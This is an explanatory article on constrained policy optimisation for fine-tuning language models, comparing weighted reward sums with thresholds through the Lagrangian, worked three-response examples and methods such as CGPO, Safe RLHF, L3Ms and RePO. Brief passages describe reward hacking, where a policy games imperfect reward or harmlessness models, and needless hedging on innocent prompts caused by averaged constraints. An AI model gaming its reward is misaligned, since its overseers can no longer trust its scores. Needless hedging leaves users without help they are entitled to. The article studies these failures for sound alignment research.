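# Constrained policy optimisation with stratification for aligning language models

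## Fine-tuning a language model against several criteria

Constrained policy optimisation fine-tunes a language model to meet several criteria at once. For example, its responses may need to be helpful without assisting crimes, or correct within a length limit. The usual method scores each response on every criterion and trains the model to raise a weighted sum of the scores. A constrained method instead trains the model to maximise one score while keeping each of the others at or above a set minimum, even when letting one fall below its minimum would raise the first score.

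The phrase "constrained policy optimization with stratification" comes from the abstract of *The Perfect Blend* (late September 2024), by Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta. Their method, Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), enforces the criteria with pass-or-fail checks. Stratification means splitting the training material into groups and applying different training rules to each. CGPO does this most visibly by sorting prompts by task.

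### Policies, reward models and judges

A user's input to a language model is a prompt, *x*, and the model's full answer is a response, *y*. The model produces the response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A language model is therefore a policy, π(*y*|*x*). Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this setting is simpler than classical reinforcement learning. The prompt comes from a fixed dataset, the response counts as a single action, and the episode ends there. By contrast, each movement a robot makes changes the situation in which it makes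 the next.

Nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers instead ask people to compare two responses to the same prompt, and train a reward model on the comparisons. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). The Bradley-Terry formula connects this number to the comparisons:

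$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers the first response. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of two gives 88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding five points to every score would change nothing. Xu and colleagues add that scores for different prompts can lie in quite different ranges, because training only compares responses to the same prompt. Anyone who wants to set a minimum, such as "harmlessness of at least 2", therefore has to look at which responses get a 2 to know what that minimum means.

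Other criteria have a yes-or-no answer, and for these a judge can take the reward model's place: a program or language model that says whether a response passes or fails one criterion. Xu and colleagues use scripts that match strings or run code to check things like word limits and the answers to mathematics problems, and language models to detect unsafe content or factual errors. They added judges because their reward models made mistakes that a separate check could catch, such as giving a high score to a wrong solution or to a refusal of an innocent question. (Elsewhere, "LLM-as-a-judge" often means a model that reads two responses and names the better one. That does the work of a reward model and involves no pass mark.)

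### The objective and the optimisers

Training could simply maximise the average score. But a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human preferences, and a policy that chases its score too far can end up producing nonsense. Lambert mentions repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training:

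$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the expected reward over prompts from the dataset and responses from the policy. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

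In practice, researchers estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the policy being trained and averaging the difference between their log-probabilities under that policy and the reference policy. A response that is ten times as likely under the trained policy contributes log 10, or about 2.3. If the two policies are identical, the divergence is zero. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers have tried many other ways of keeping a policy close to the reference, but Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use this one.

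If the policy could be any probability distribution at all, the problem would have an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here *Z*(*x*) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its score. If one response scores β points above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is *e* (about 2.7) times what it was under the reference policy. A real network can only approximate this distribution, and an optimiser finds the approximation. Four optimisers recur in the literature on constraints.

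Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses from the current policy and uses a second trained network to estimate how much better or worse each was than expected. It then makes the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely, clipping the objective so that moving a token's probability beyond a set fraction in one update brings no further gain.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the second network. It samples a group of *G* responses to one prompt and standardises their scores within the group:

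$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Responses with a positive *A* become more likely and responses with a negative *A* less so.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples. Rearranging the exact solution above for *r* and substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference policy.

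The simplest of the four is fine-tuning on the best of several samples, also known as rejection sampling. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the policy is then fine-tuned on the highest-scoring one. RAFT (reward ranked fine-tuning) repeats these steps over multiple rounds.

### The weighted sum and its problems

PPO, GRPO and best-of-several fine-tuning all work from one number per response. Several criteria give several numbers, and the usual remedy is to add them up:

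$$r_{\mathrm{sum}}(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_n r_n(x,y)$$

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes this as a standard approach for GRPO with multiple rewards. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a single reward model on three helpfulness comparisons for every harmlessness comparison. Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024) point out in *L3Ms* that setting such a ratio in the data is another way of choosing weights.

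One criticism of weighting the criteria is that developers find the weights by trial and error. If summaries have to stay under 100 words, for example, the developer guesses a weight for brevity, trains the model, measures the summaries, then changes the weight and trains again. The weight is only an indirect way to enforce the word limit.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) varied the reward weights systematically and showed how indirectly they affect a model's behaviour. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model with seven billion parameters, on competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Under equal weights, GRPO cut the share of over-long answers on the AIME mathematics competition from 85.6 to 2.1 per cent, while accuracy fell from 55.4 to 50.2 per cent. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, as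 a developer who cared more about accuracy would naturally do, changed the share of over-long answers by less than half a percentage point. The share clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25. Liu and colleagues argue that the model maximises the length reward first, almost regardless of its weight, because a short answer is much easier to produce than a correct one.

GRPO's standardisation removes further information from the reward signal. Suppose two responses are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. If their totals are 0 and 1, their standardised scores are −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same standardised scores, so meeting both criteria earns no more credit than meeting one. GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, standardises each reward separately before adding them. They also tried granting the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, this raised accuracy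 on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, but it also raised the share of over-long answers from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Making one criterion a condition for earning any reward on another is close to imposing a constraint. The weight experiment is narrow, covering one model and two criteria of very unequal difficulty, but it shows that a weight can be a poor way to state a priority.

Practitioners also complain of reward hacking, in which a policy learns to produce responses that score well without being good. Lambert describes an experiment from the same 2022 work by Bai and colleagues, who split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. The problem is worse with several reward models. Xu and colleagues observe that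 each may have its own flaws, and that no single stopping point suits them all. If the scores are summed, an inflated score on one criterion can also offset a real failure on another.

### The constrained problem

The alternative is to say outright which scores must reach which level. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give a general statement, which with a single primary score reads:

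$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_0(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[r_j(x,y)\big] \ge b_j, \quad j = 1,\dots,m$$

The score *r*₀ is the primary objective, and it may itself be a weighted sum. Each further score *r*ⱼ has a threshold *b*ⱼ, and each inequality is a constraint. A policy that satisfies all the constraints is feasible, and the solution is the best feasible policy. For the summaries, let *r*₁ be minus the number of words and *b*₁ be −100. The constraint limits the average length to 100 words. Some summaries may still be longer, since the expectation averages over all prompts and responses. CGPO's judges are meant to enforce a stricter requirement, which applies to every single response.

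Safety is the leading application. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains one model on judgements of helpfulness and another on judgements of harmfulness. In the notation of *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), Safe RLHF maximises the expected helpfulness score, less the KL penalty, while keeping the expected harm score *c* at or below a limit τ. This is the same problem with *r*₁ = −*c* and *b*₁ = −τ. Several harms can also each have their own limit, and *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives toxicity, deception and privacy violations as examples.

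The constrained form addresses the complaint about weights fairly directly, since the developer states the requirement and the algorithm determines how much weight to give it. How much trial and error this saves depends on the score. A Bradley-Terry score, unlike a word count, has no natural units, so somebody still has to read responses to choose the threshold. Thresholds can also conflict so badly that no policy meets them all, which cannot happen with a weighted sum. Li and colleagues assume in their proofs that some policy meets every threshold by a margin.

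Constrained optimisation is still vulnerable to reward hacking. A constraint stops a high primary score from offsetting a failure on another criterion, but it does not make the scores more accurate. If the harmlessness model rates some harmful responses as harmless, a policy can reach the threshold by producing those responses.

### Two ambiguous terms

"Constrained policy optimization" is also the name of an algorithm from a different field, usually shortened to CPO. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues wanted to train controllers for machines that work near people, and they tested the algorithm on simulated robot locomotion. Each update maximises an estimate of the gain in reward while keeping an estimate of each constrained quantity within its limit. It also caps the KL divergence from the previous step's policy, whereas RLHF measures the divergence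 from a fixed reference policy. The paper proves a bound on how far any one update can overshoot a limit. The name is still used in this sense, and *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, lists CPO among the related algorithms. Meta's CGPO has a similar name and the same broad aim, but it does not use this update.

The word "cost" comes from the same tradition. Achiam and colleagues work with constrained Markov decision processes, a standard model of sequential decisions in which every quantity with an upper limit is called a cost. Papers on language models adopted the word for harm scores. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, refers to a "cost signal that quantifies harmfulness". A low-cost response in this sense is harmless, even if it took a lot of computing to produce. *BSO* (2026) uses both this sense and the everyday one, calling Safe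 RLHF's harm scorer a "cost model" and, a few lines later, the expense of training "the cost of online RL". In Meta's abstract, the title phrase follows the word "cost-efficient", so the natural reading of "cost" there is expense.

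## How a threshold differs from a weight

For the standard objective with a KL penalty, the best policy that meets a threshold is also the best policy for some weighted sum of the same scores. A developer who knew the right weight would gain nothing from using a threshold. The threshold is useful because nobody knows that weight in advance, and because the right weight changes whenever the model or the data change.

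### From a constraint to a weight

Take a primary score *r*, a safety score *g*, and a requirement that average safety reach *b*. The Lagrangian combines them in one expression:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[g] - b\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The multiplier λ sets how much *L* falls for each unit of safety below *b*. To see why this expression captures the constraint, suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make *L* as small as possible. If the policy falls short of *b*, the opponent can push *L* towards minus infinity by raising λ. If the policy meets *b*, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves the original objective. So the policy with the highest *L* against this opponent is the best one that satisfies the constraint.

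Now hold λ fixed. The term −λ*b* is the same for every policy, and what remains is the ordinary RLHF objective with *r* + λ*g* as the score. The exact solution given earlier therefore applies, with *r* + λ*g* in place of *r*:

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)+\lambda g(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, show why this is the best policy. Solving the formula for π_ref and substituting it into the objective gives, for any one prompt,

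$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r+\lambda g - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right] = \beta\log Z_\lambda(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So π_λ is the only optimal policy for this λ.

That leaves the choice of λ. Putting π_λ back into the Lagrangian gives a function of λ alone:

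$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log Z_\lambda(x)\big] - \lambda b, \qquad D'(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g] - b$$

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that *D* is convex, and that its minimum over λ ≥ 0 gives the right multiplier as long as some policy's average safety exceeds the threshold *b* by a margin. The slope of *D* is the average safety of π_λ minus *b*. So at the minimum, either the average safety equals *b*, or λ is zero because the policy meets *b* without any penalty.

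Huang and colleagues use this to compute λ before any training. In one illustration, they drew 128 responses from a seven-billion-parameter model for each of 1,000 prompts, scored them, and minimised *D* on the scores. A developer can then run ordinary training once, with the resulting λ as a fixed weight, and can reuse the same scores for a different threshold or β.

### Three responses to one prompt

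A small example shows how weights and thresholds behave. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses:

| Response | Reward *r* | Safety *g* |
|---|---|---|
| A, a full answer | 1 | 0 |
| B, a careful answer | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| C, a refusal | 0 | 1 |

The weighted score *r* + λ*g* is 1 for A, 0.3 + 0.6λ for B and λ for C. Without a KL penalty, the policy always answers in full (A) if λ is below 1 and always refuses (C) if λ is above 1. B would need λ above 1.17 to beat A and below 0.75 to beat C, so B never has the highest score.

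Now require average safety of at least 0.6 instead. Always giving B would satisfy this with an average reward of 0.3. A policy that gives A 40 per cent of the time and C 60 per cent of the time has the same average safety and a reward of 0.4, which is the best any policy can do. The matching multiplier is λ = 1, where A and C tie. It is also the price of the requirement: raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 changes the mixture to 30 and 70 per cent, and costs 0.1 of reward for 0.1 of safety. (Whether anyone would want a model that answers a dangerous question in full 40 per cent of the time is another matter, and concerns what the constraint averages over.)

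Next, add a KL penalty with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each response a third of the time. With a weight of 1.04, the combined scores are 1 for A, 0.924 for B and 1.04 for C. Subtracting A's score from each, dividing by 0.1 and exponentiating gives relative probabilities of 1, *e*^(−0.76) = 0.468 and *e*^(0.4) = 1.492. They add up to 2.960, so the probabilities are 0.338, 0.158 and 0.504. Average safety is 0.6 × 0.158 + 0.504, or about 0.60. The same steps for two other weights give:

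| Weight λ | A | B | C | Average reward | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 64% | 13% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| 1.04 | 34% | 16% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 1.2 | 10% | 13% | 77% | 0.14 | 0.85 |

With the KL penalty, average safety changes gradually around λ = 1 instead of switching suddenly, but the change is still steep. Lowering the weight from 1.04 to 0.9 halves average safety. Huang and colleagues' analysis of *D* shows that, in general, average safety rises with λ at a rate equal to the variance of the safety score among a prompt's responses, averaged over prompts and divided by β. Here that rate is about 2, so an error of 0.01 in the weight changes average safety by about 0.02.

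### What the threshold adds

B's safety is exactly 0.6, so the average safety is 0.6 whenever C is 1.5 times as likely as A. With a uniform reference policy, the right multiplier is therefore λ = 1 + β ln 1.5, which is 1.04 in this example.

The threshold of 0.6 can stay the same when the reference policy or the reward model changes, but the weight that achieves it has to change. Suppose the reference policy already refuses 60 per cent of the time and gives A and B 20 per cent each. The multiplier for the same threshold falls to 0.93. A developer who kept the old weight of 1.04 would get average safety of 0.80, with much more refusal than is needed to meet the threshold. If instead a newly trained reward model spreads its scores twice as widely, so that A scores 2 and B scores 0.6, the multiplier rises to 2.04. Under the old weight, the policy would then almost always give the full answer.

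The multiplier can also fall to zero. Suppose every prompt is innocent and has two possible responses, a direct one with reward 0.5 and safety 0.7, and a heavily hedged one with reward 0.3 and safety 1. With β at 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, training on the reward alone gives the direct answer 88 per cent of the time and average safety of 0.74. This is already above the threshold of 0.6, so λ is zero. A fixed safety weight of 1.04 would instead produce the hedged answer 75 per cent of the time, which raises safety further than the threshold requires.

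However, the same multiplier applies to every prompt in the dataset. If half the prompts are innocent ones like these and half are like the earlier example, the multiplier is about 0.89, and the policy hedges on the innocent prompts about two-thirds of the time. An average constraint has no effect if the model is already safe enough overall, but otherwise it can change the model's responses even to prompts on which the model was safe enough.

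A threshold can also express a preference that no single weight can. Under the requirement of 0.6, always giving B is acceptable and always giving A is not, so B is better. But if the policy must refuse 60 per cent of the time and can choose between A and B only for the remaining 40 per cent, both mixtures meet the requirement, and A is better because it gives the higher reward (0.4 against 0.12). The ranking of A and B therefore depends on what they are mixed with. A weighted sum cannot produce this reversal, because each response contributes the same score regardless of the other responses. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines the claim that a single reward can express any goal. It lists constrained problems among the challenges to that claim because they can violate the independence condition, which forbids such reversals. Constrained problems can also violate continuity, since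 a tiny loss of safety at the threshold makes an acceptable policy unacceptable.

### The scalarization fallacy

Several papers warn against replacing a constraint with a fixed weight. Wachi and colleagues write that fixing λ and solving the resulting unconstrained problem is "not always advisable", and they call doing so the scalarization fallacy. They cite *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which calls the reduction defective even when λ has its optimal value. This claim seems to contradict the closed form above.

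Ding and colleagues adapt a counterexample from Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). An agent starts in a left-hand state three-quarters of the time and in a right-hand state otherwise, and only its first step counts. From the left it can stay, which scores 0 on both the reward and the constrained criterion, or move, which scores 1 on the reward but −1 on the constrained criterion. Starting on the right scores 1 on both. If the constrained score must average at least zero, the best policy when starting on the left is to stay with probability two-thirds. The correct multiplier on the constrained score is 1, which makes staying and moving worth the same. Because the example has no KL penalty, every policy then solves the weighted problem, including always moving, which breaks the constraint.

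In the three-response example without a KL penalty, A and C tie in the same way at λ = 1. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy does equally well on average, but only random play is safe if the opponent can adapt. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) make the same argument in *ReLOAD*, but add that a weighted sum does almost as well when a threshold is close to the highest or lowest achievable value, because one score then dominates. Thresholds in between can cause large swings in behaviour. When they trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit, it swung between walking normally and lying on the ground within a single training run.

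A KL penalty breaks these ties, because the weighted problem has exactly one solution for any β above zero. At the right λ, that solution is the constrained optimum. Wachi and colleagues include the penalty in their objective and write the constrained optimum in this form in their first theorem, so mathematically the fallacy affects their problem only if λ is wrong. Huang and colleagues correctly say that the optimal λ gives the constrained optimum, but an arbitrary fixed λ need not. There is no real dispute, since Dongsheng Ding is an author of both papers. The earlier one adds an entropy term, which rewards randomness, and a small term in λ to make the solution unique.

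Finding λ is the harder part, especially when β is small. With β = 0.01 in the three-response example, a weight of 0.98 gives average safety of 0.12 and a weight of 1.02 gives 0.88. Wachi and colleagues' bounds on lost reward and on constraint violation are similarly sensitive, growing exponentially with the error in λ divided by β. They call the choice of λ an unresolved issue for their method. Measurements of a language model's safety are noisy, and retraining the model for each new λ takes a lot of compute, so they tried a range of settings in their experiments. With several constraints the search gets much larger, since trying ten values for each of four weights would take 10,000 training runs. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this point about control problems generally. Even if some single reward would produce the desired behaviour,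 it may be too complicated for a person to write down.

A penalty may also influence the optimiser more or less than its weight suggests. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a toy environment where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding lava, and tests weights from 0 to 1 on the lava penalty. When GRPO standardised the summed rewards, even a weight of 0.01 nearly eliminated visits to lava. Standardisation helps to explain this, since it cancels the weight when the responses in a group tie on the main reward. The λ in the closed form describes the best policy for the stated objective, but GRPO with this standardisation optimises a somewhat different one.

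Finally, the closed form assumes that the policy can be any distribution. If a network could give only one response to the prompt, a threshold of 0.6 would select B, which no weight can do. So when a model cannot mix responses freely, weighted sums cannot reach some solutions. Neither can any method that enforces the threshold purely by adjusting λ, because at each λ it still maximises a weighted sum. Real language models are far more flexible than this, and it is unclear how much the limitation matters in practice. Wachi and colleagues report a result that may bear on this. In theory, a model trained for helpfulness and then safety should match one trained in the opposite order. The two orders usually gave comparable results, but in some settings there was a noticeable gap. They suspect limited capacity or imperfect optimisation, but say they have no definitive explanation.

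### The reasons given for L3Ms

Dhillon and colleagues make perhaps the most direct case for minimum requirements. Their L3Ms (Lagrange Large Language Models) are fine-tuned to imitate example responses while meeting minimum average scores on chosen criteria. Developers who tune weights by trial and error are already checking their models against minimum requirements, so Dhillon and colleagues prefer to include those requirements in the training problem. The right requirements also depend on the application, since a scholar wants a chatbot to be factual but a novelist may want the opposite.

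They add that a constraint stops affecting training once the model satisfies it, whereas a weighted sum keeps rewarding higher scores. The satisfied constraint's multiplier is zero, a property that optimisation theory calls complementary slackness. Their clearest example is a requirement that responses average between 50 and 100 tokens. One score rewards length and the other rewards brevity, so weighting them equally gives zero for every response. Unequal weights would make responses longer or shorter, but the developer would have to know which score to favour and by how much. With two thresholds, only the limit that the model breaks gets a positive multiplier.

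L3Ms enforce the thresholds with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows as an average score approaches its minimum. For a constraint that the model meets with slack *s*, the barrier acts like a multiplier of μ/(*ks*), where *k* is the number of constraints and μ is a setting that shrinks during training. The effective multiplier on any constraint with slack therefore approaches zero as μ does.

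Dhillon and colleagues tested this by training LLaMA-7B to follow instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning gave responses averaging 121.6 tokens. Requiring 100 to 150 tokens, a range that model already met, barely changed the average, which was 120.7. Ranges of 50 to 75 and 75 to 100 gave averages of 64.4 and 88.2. The loss on the example responses stayed between 0.804 and 0.811 across all the length limits, compared with 0.805 for ordinary fine-tuning. The averages of 64.4 and 88.2 are close to the middle of their ranges, though a model that would otherwise write about 120 tokens should settle near the upper limit. The barrier was probably still affecting training after the model had met the requirement, so the constraint's influence had faded less completely than the theory predicts.

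The second experiment used minimum scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Requiring a helpfulness score of 4 and a harmlessness score of 0 did not raise the loss, which was 0.804, while requiring 2 and 4 gave a loss of 0.820. A method that learns its multipliers also met the thresholds, but it overshot them and had slightly higher losses, of 0.822 to 0.825. These experiments show that a developer can state a requirement and get a model that meets it on average. The comparisons were with ordinary fine-tuning and learned multipliers, so a carefully tuned weighted sum might have done as well.

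### The case for plain weights

A weighted sum is simple because it works with any optimiser that accepts a reward and has no multiplier to adjust during training. It also always has a solution, whereas a threshold can be impossible to meet. If a developer asked for average safety of 1.1 in the three-response example, the policy would always fall short, and a multiplier that rose while it did so would rise forever. A developer can also approximately solve the constrained problem with a weighted sum, by training at several weights and keeping the most helpful model that passes a safety test.

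Weights also spare the developer from having to justify a threshold. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), which applies thresholds while a model generates its response rather than during training, argues that this is not especially hard. It draws on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people pursue their main goal and settle for "good enough" on the rest. In one experiment, a reward model scored responses for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged more than 90 per cent of those scoring at least −12 to be harmless, which suggests −12 as a threshold. Huang and colleagues instead require the trained policy to beat the reference policy by a set margin. This has the advantage that adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores, which doesn't change a Bradley-Terry model's predictions, doesn't affect the constraint either. Both approaches make the threshold easier to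 interpret, but someone still has to decide why 90 per cent is enough, or how large the margin should be.

A constrained objective also doesn't reward exceeding the threshold. Once average safety reaches 0.6, a further gain in safety makes the objective worse if it lowers reward even slightly. This suits a word limit, where a summary of 80 words is no more compliant than one of 95, better than it suits harm, where most developers would accept slightly less helpfulness for a large improvement. For criteria like harm, a weight, or a threshold combined with a small weight on the same score, may be closer to what the developer wants.

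## What must stay above the threshold: the average or every response

In the three-response example, a policy that answers a dangerous question in full 40 per cent of the time still meets an average safety requirement of 0.6, because its refusals raise the average. A developer who finds this unacceptable can keep the score and the threshold but change what must reach it. The threshold could apply to the average over all prompts, the average for each prompt, a set share of the responses, or every response.

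### Four requirements

With *g* as the safety score and *b* as the threshold, the requirements are:

| Requirement | Condition |
|---|---|
| Average over all prompts | $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}[g(x,y)] \ge b$ |
| Average for each prompt | $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[g(x,y)] \ge b$ for every $x$ |
| Set probability of passing | $P\big(g(x,y)\ge b\big) \ge 1-\alpha$ |
| Every response | $P\big(g(x,y)\ge b\big) = 1$ |

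A policy that meets the requirement for every response also meets the other three, and a sufficient average on each prompt guarantees a sufficient average overall. Meeting the set probability requirement neither guarantees a sufficient average nor follows from one. If 95 per cent of responses score 1 and the rest score −20, then 95 per cent pass a threshold of 0.5, but the average is −0.05. If half score 0 and half score 1, the average reaches 0.5 although only half pass. When a criterion is scored 0 for a fail and 1 for a pass, the average score equals the share of responses that pass.

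*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) sets requirements for each prompt. In its safety task, a model learns to imitate a helpful but unsafe model, but must keep its own probability of refusing above one threshold on every unsafe prompt and below another on every safe prompt. Each training example gets its own multiplier.

Separate multipliers would help with the earlier dataset of half innocent and half dangerous prompts. When only the overall average has to reach 0.6, safety averages 0.90 on the innocent prompts and 0.30 on the dangerous ones. If each prompt has to reach 0.6, the multiplier is zero on the innocent prompts and 1.04 on the dangerous ones. The policy then hedges on 12 per cent of innocent prompts instead of 66 per cent, and fully answers 34 per cent of dangerous ones instead of 65 per cent. Average reward falls from 0.53 to 0.43.

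In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) require responses to stay above the threshold with a set probability. They fine-tune a model on a new task and measure how far the log-probability of each of 5,000 safe example responses falls below its original value. In their main experiments, at most 5 per cent of the examples may fall by more than 0.1, which means losing about a tenth of the original probability. They prove that a limit on the average fall can still leave a sizeable share of examples beyond the acceptable limit. The average restricts that share only when gains on some examples cannot offset falls on others. In that case, an average fall of 0.05 means that at most half the examples can fall by 0.1 or more.

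The three-response example shows how much the choice matters. With a threshold of 0.5 and no KL penalty, the best policies are:

| Requirement | A (full answer) | B (careful answer) | C (refusal) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average safety of 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% of responses reach 0.5 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.37 |
| Every response reaches 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.30 |

The per-response constraint selects B, which no weighted sum could do, so the policy never gives the dangerous answer.

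With a KL penalty, the per-response problem has a simple exact solution. The policy removes every response that fails and reweights the rest by reward:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right) & \text{if } g(x,y)\ge b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, this gives B 95 per cent of the time and C the other 5 per cent. The formula contains no multiplier, but it requires the reference policy to have some chance, however small, of giving a passing response to every prompt.

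### Safety compensation

Safe RLHF is usually described as a method with an average constraint, but that was a second choice. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, first write the requirement for every response:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x,y)\le 0 \;\text{ for all } x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)$$

Dai and colleagues train the cost model on labels of "harmful" and "harmless" as well as on comparisons, so the cost *C* has a meaningful zero, unlike an ordinary Bradley-Terry score. The cost is roughly the log-odds that a response is harmful, so a cost of 0 means a 50 per cent chance of harm, 5 means 99.3 per cent, and −5 means 0.7 per cent.

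They then remark that guaranteeing safety for all responses is "not straightforward using RL methods", and replace the constraint with E[*C*] + *d* ≤ 0. Reinforcement learning can estimate an average from samples and raise or lower it, but samples can't show that every possible response is safe. The margin *d* is meant to control the probability of a harmful response, but does so only loosely. For example, if the lowest possible cost is −20, an average cost of −10 still allows almost half the responses to be harmful, with costs above zero.

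Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this weakness of the average "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model answers two prompts, with costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the constraint holds, yet the second response is unsafe. The exchange looks worse when costs are read as log-odds. Moving a response from −5 to −10 lowers its estimated chance of harm by less than one percentage point, but it offsets a five-point increase elsewhere, enough to raise another response's chance of harm from 50% to almost 100%.

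To see whether this happens in training, Peng and colleagues chose a set of prompts on which Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, already had an average cost below zero although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF did little to make the responses safer, because the average constraint was already satisfied and training could optimise for helpfulness. In the last steps, about a third of each batch of 128 responses was still unsafe, compared with only a few under their own method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO). The results were consistent across five random seeds and on prompt sets with an average cost near or above zero.

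### Rectifying the cost

RePO replaces the cost *C* with the rectified cost, max(*C*, 0). In the two-prompt example, −10 becomes 0 and 5 stays 5, so the average is 2.5 and the violation is visible. Because rectified costs are never negative, their average is zero only if all of them are zero (apart from cases with probability zero). Requiring a zero average is therefore the same as requiring every response to pass, but reinforcement learning can estimate an average. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for safety-critical tasks in general, also uses costs that are never negative, so an expected cost of zero means that the agent never enters an unsafe state.

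Entesari and Fazlyab also use a similar constraint. A count of violations gives the optimiser no gradient to follow, so they constrain an upper bound on the count instead. With the settings in their main experiments, this limits the average rectified fall in log-probability to 0.005. Meeting this limit guarantees that log-probability falls by more than 0.1 on at most 5 per cent of the examples.

Each step of RePO begins with the current policy generating a batch of responses, which the reward and cost models score. The algorithm then splits the batch. Responses with a cost of zero or less count as safe, and they contribute only their reward to the update. Each unsafe response contributes

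$$\frac{\text{reward term} - \lambda \times \text{cost term}}{1+\lambda}$$

Finally, λ rises in proportion to the batch's average rectified cost, up to a fixed cap, and never falls. The split is necessary because PPO scores each response relative to what was expected. A response can be less harmful than expected and still be harmful, so rectifying the relative score would not separate safe responses from unsafe ones.

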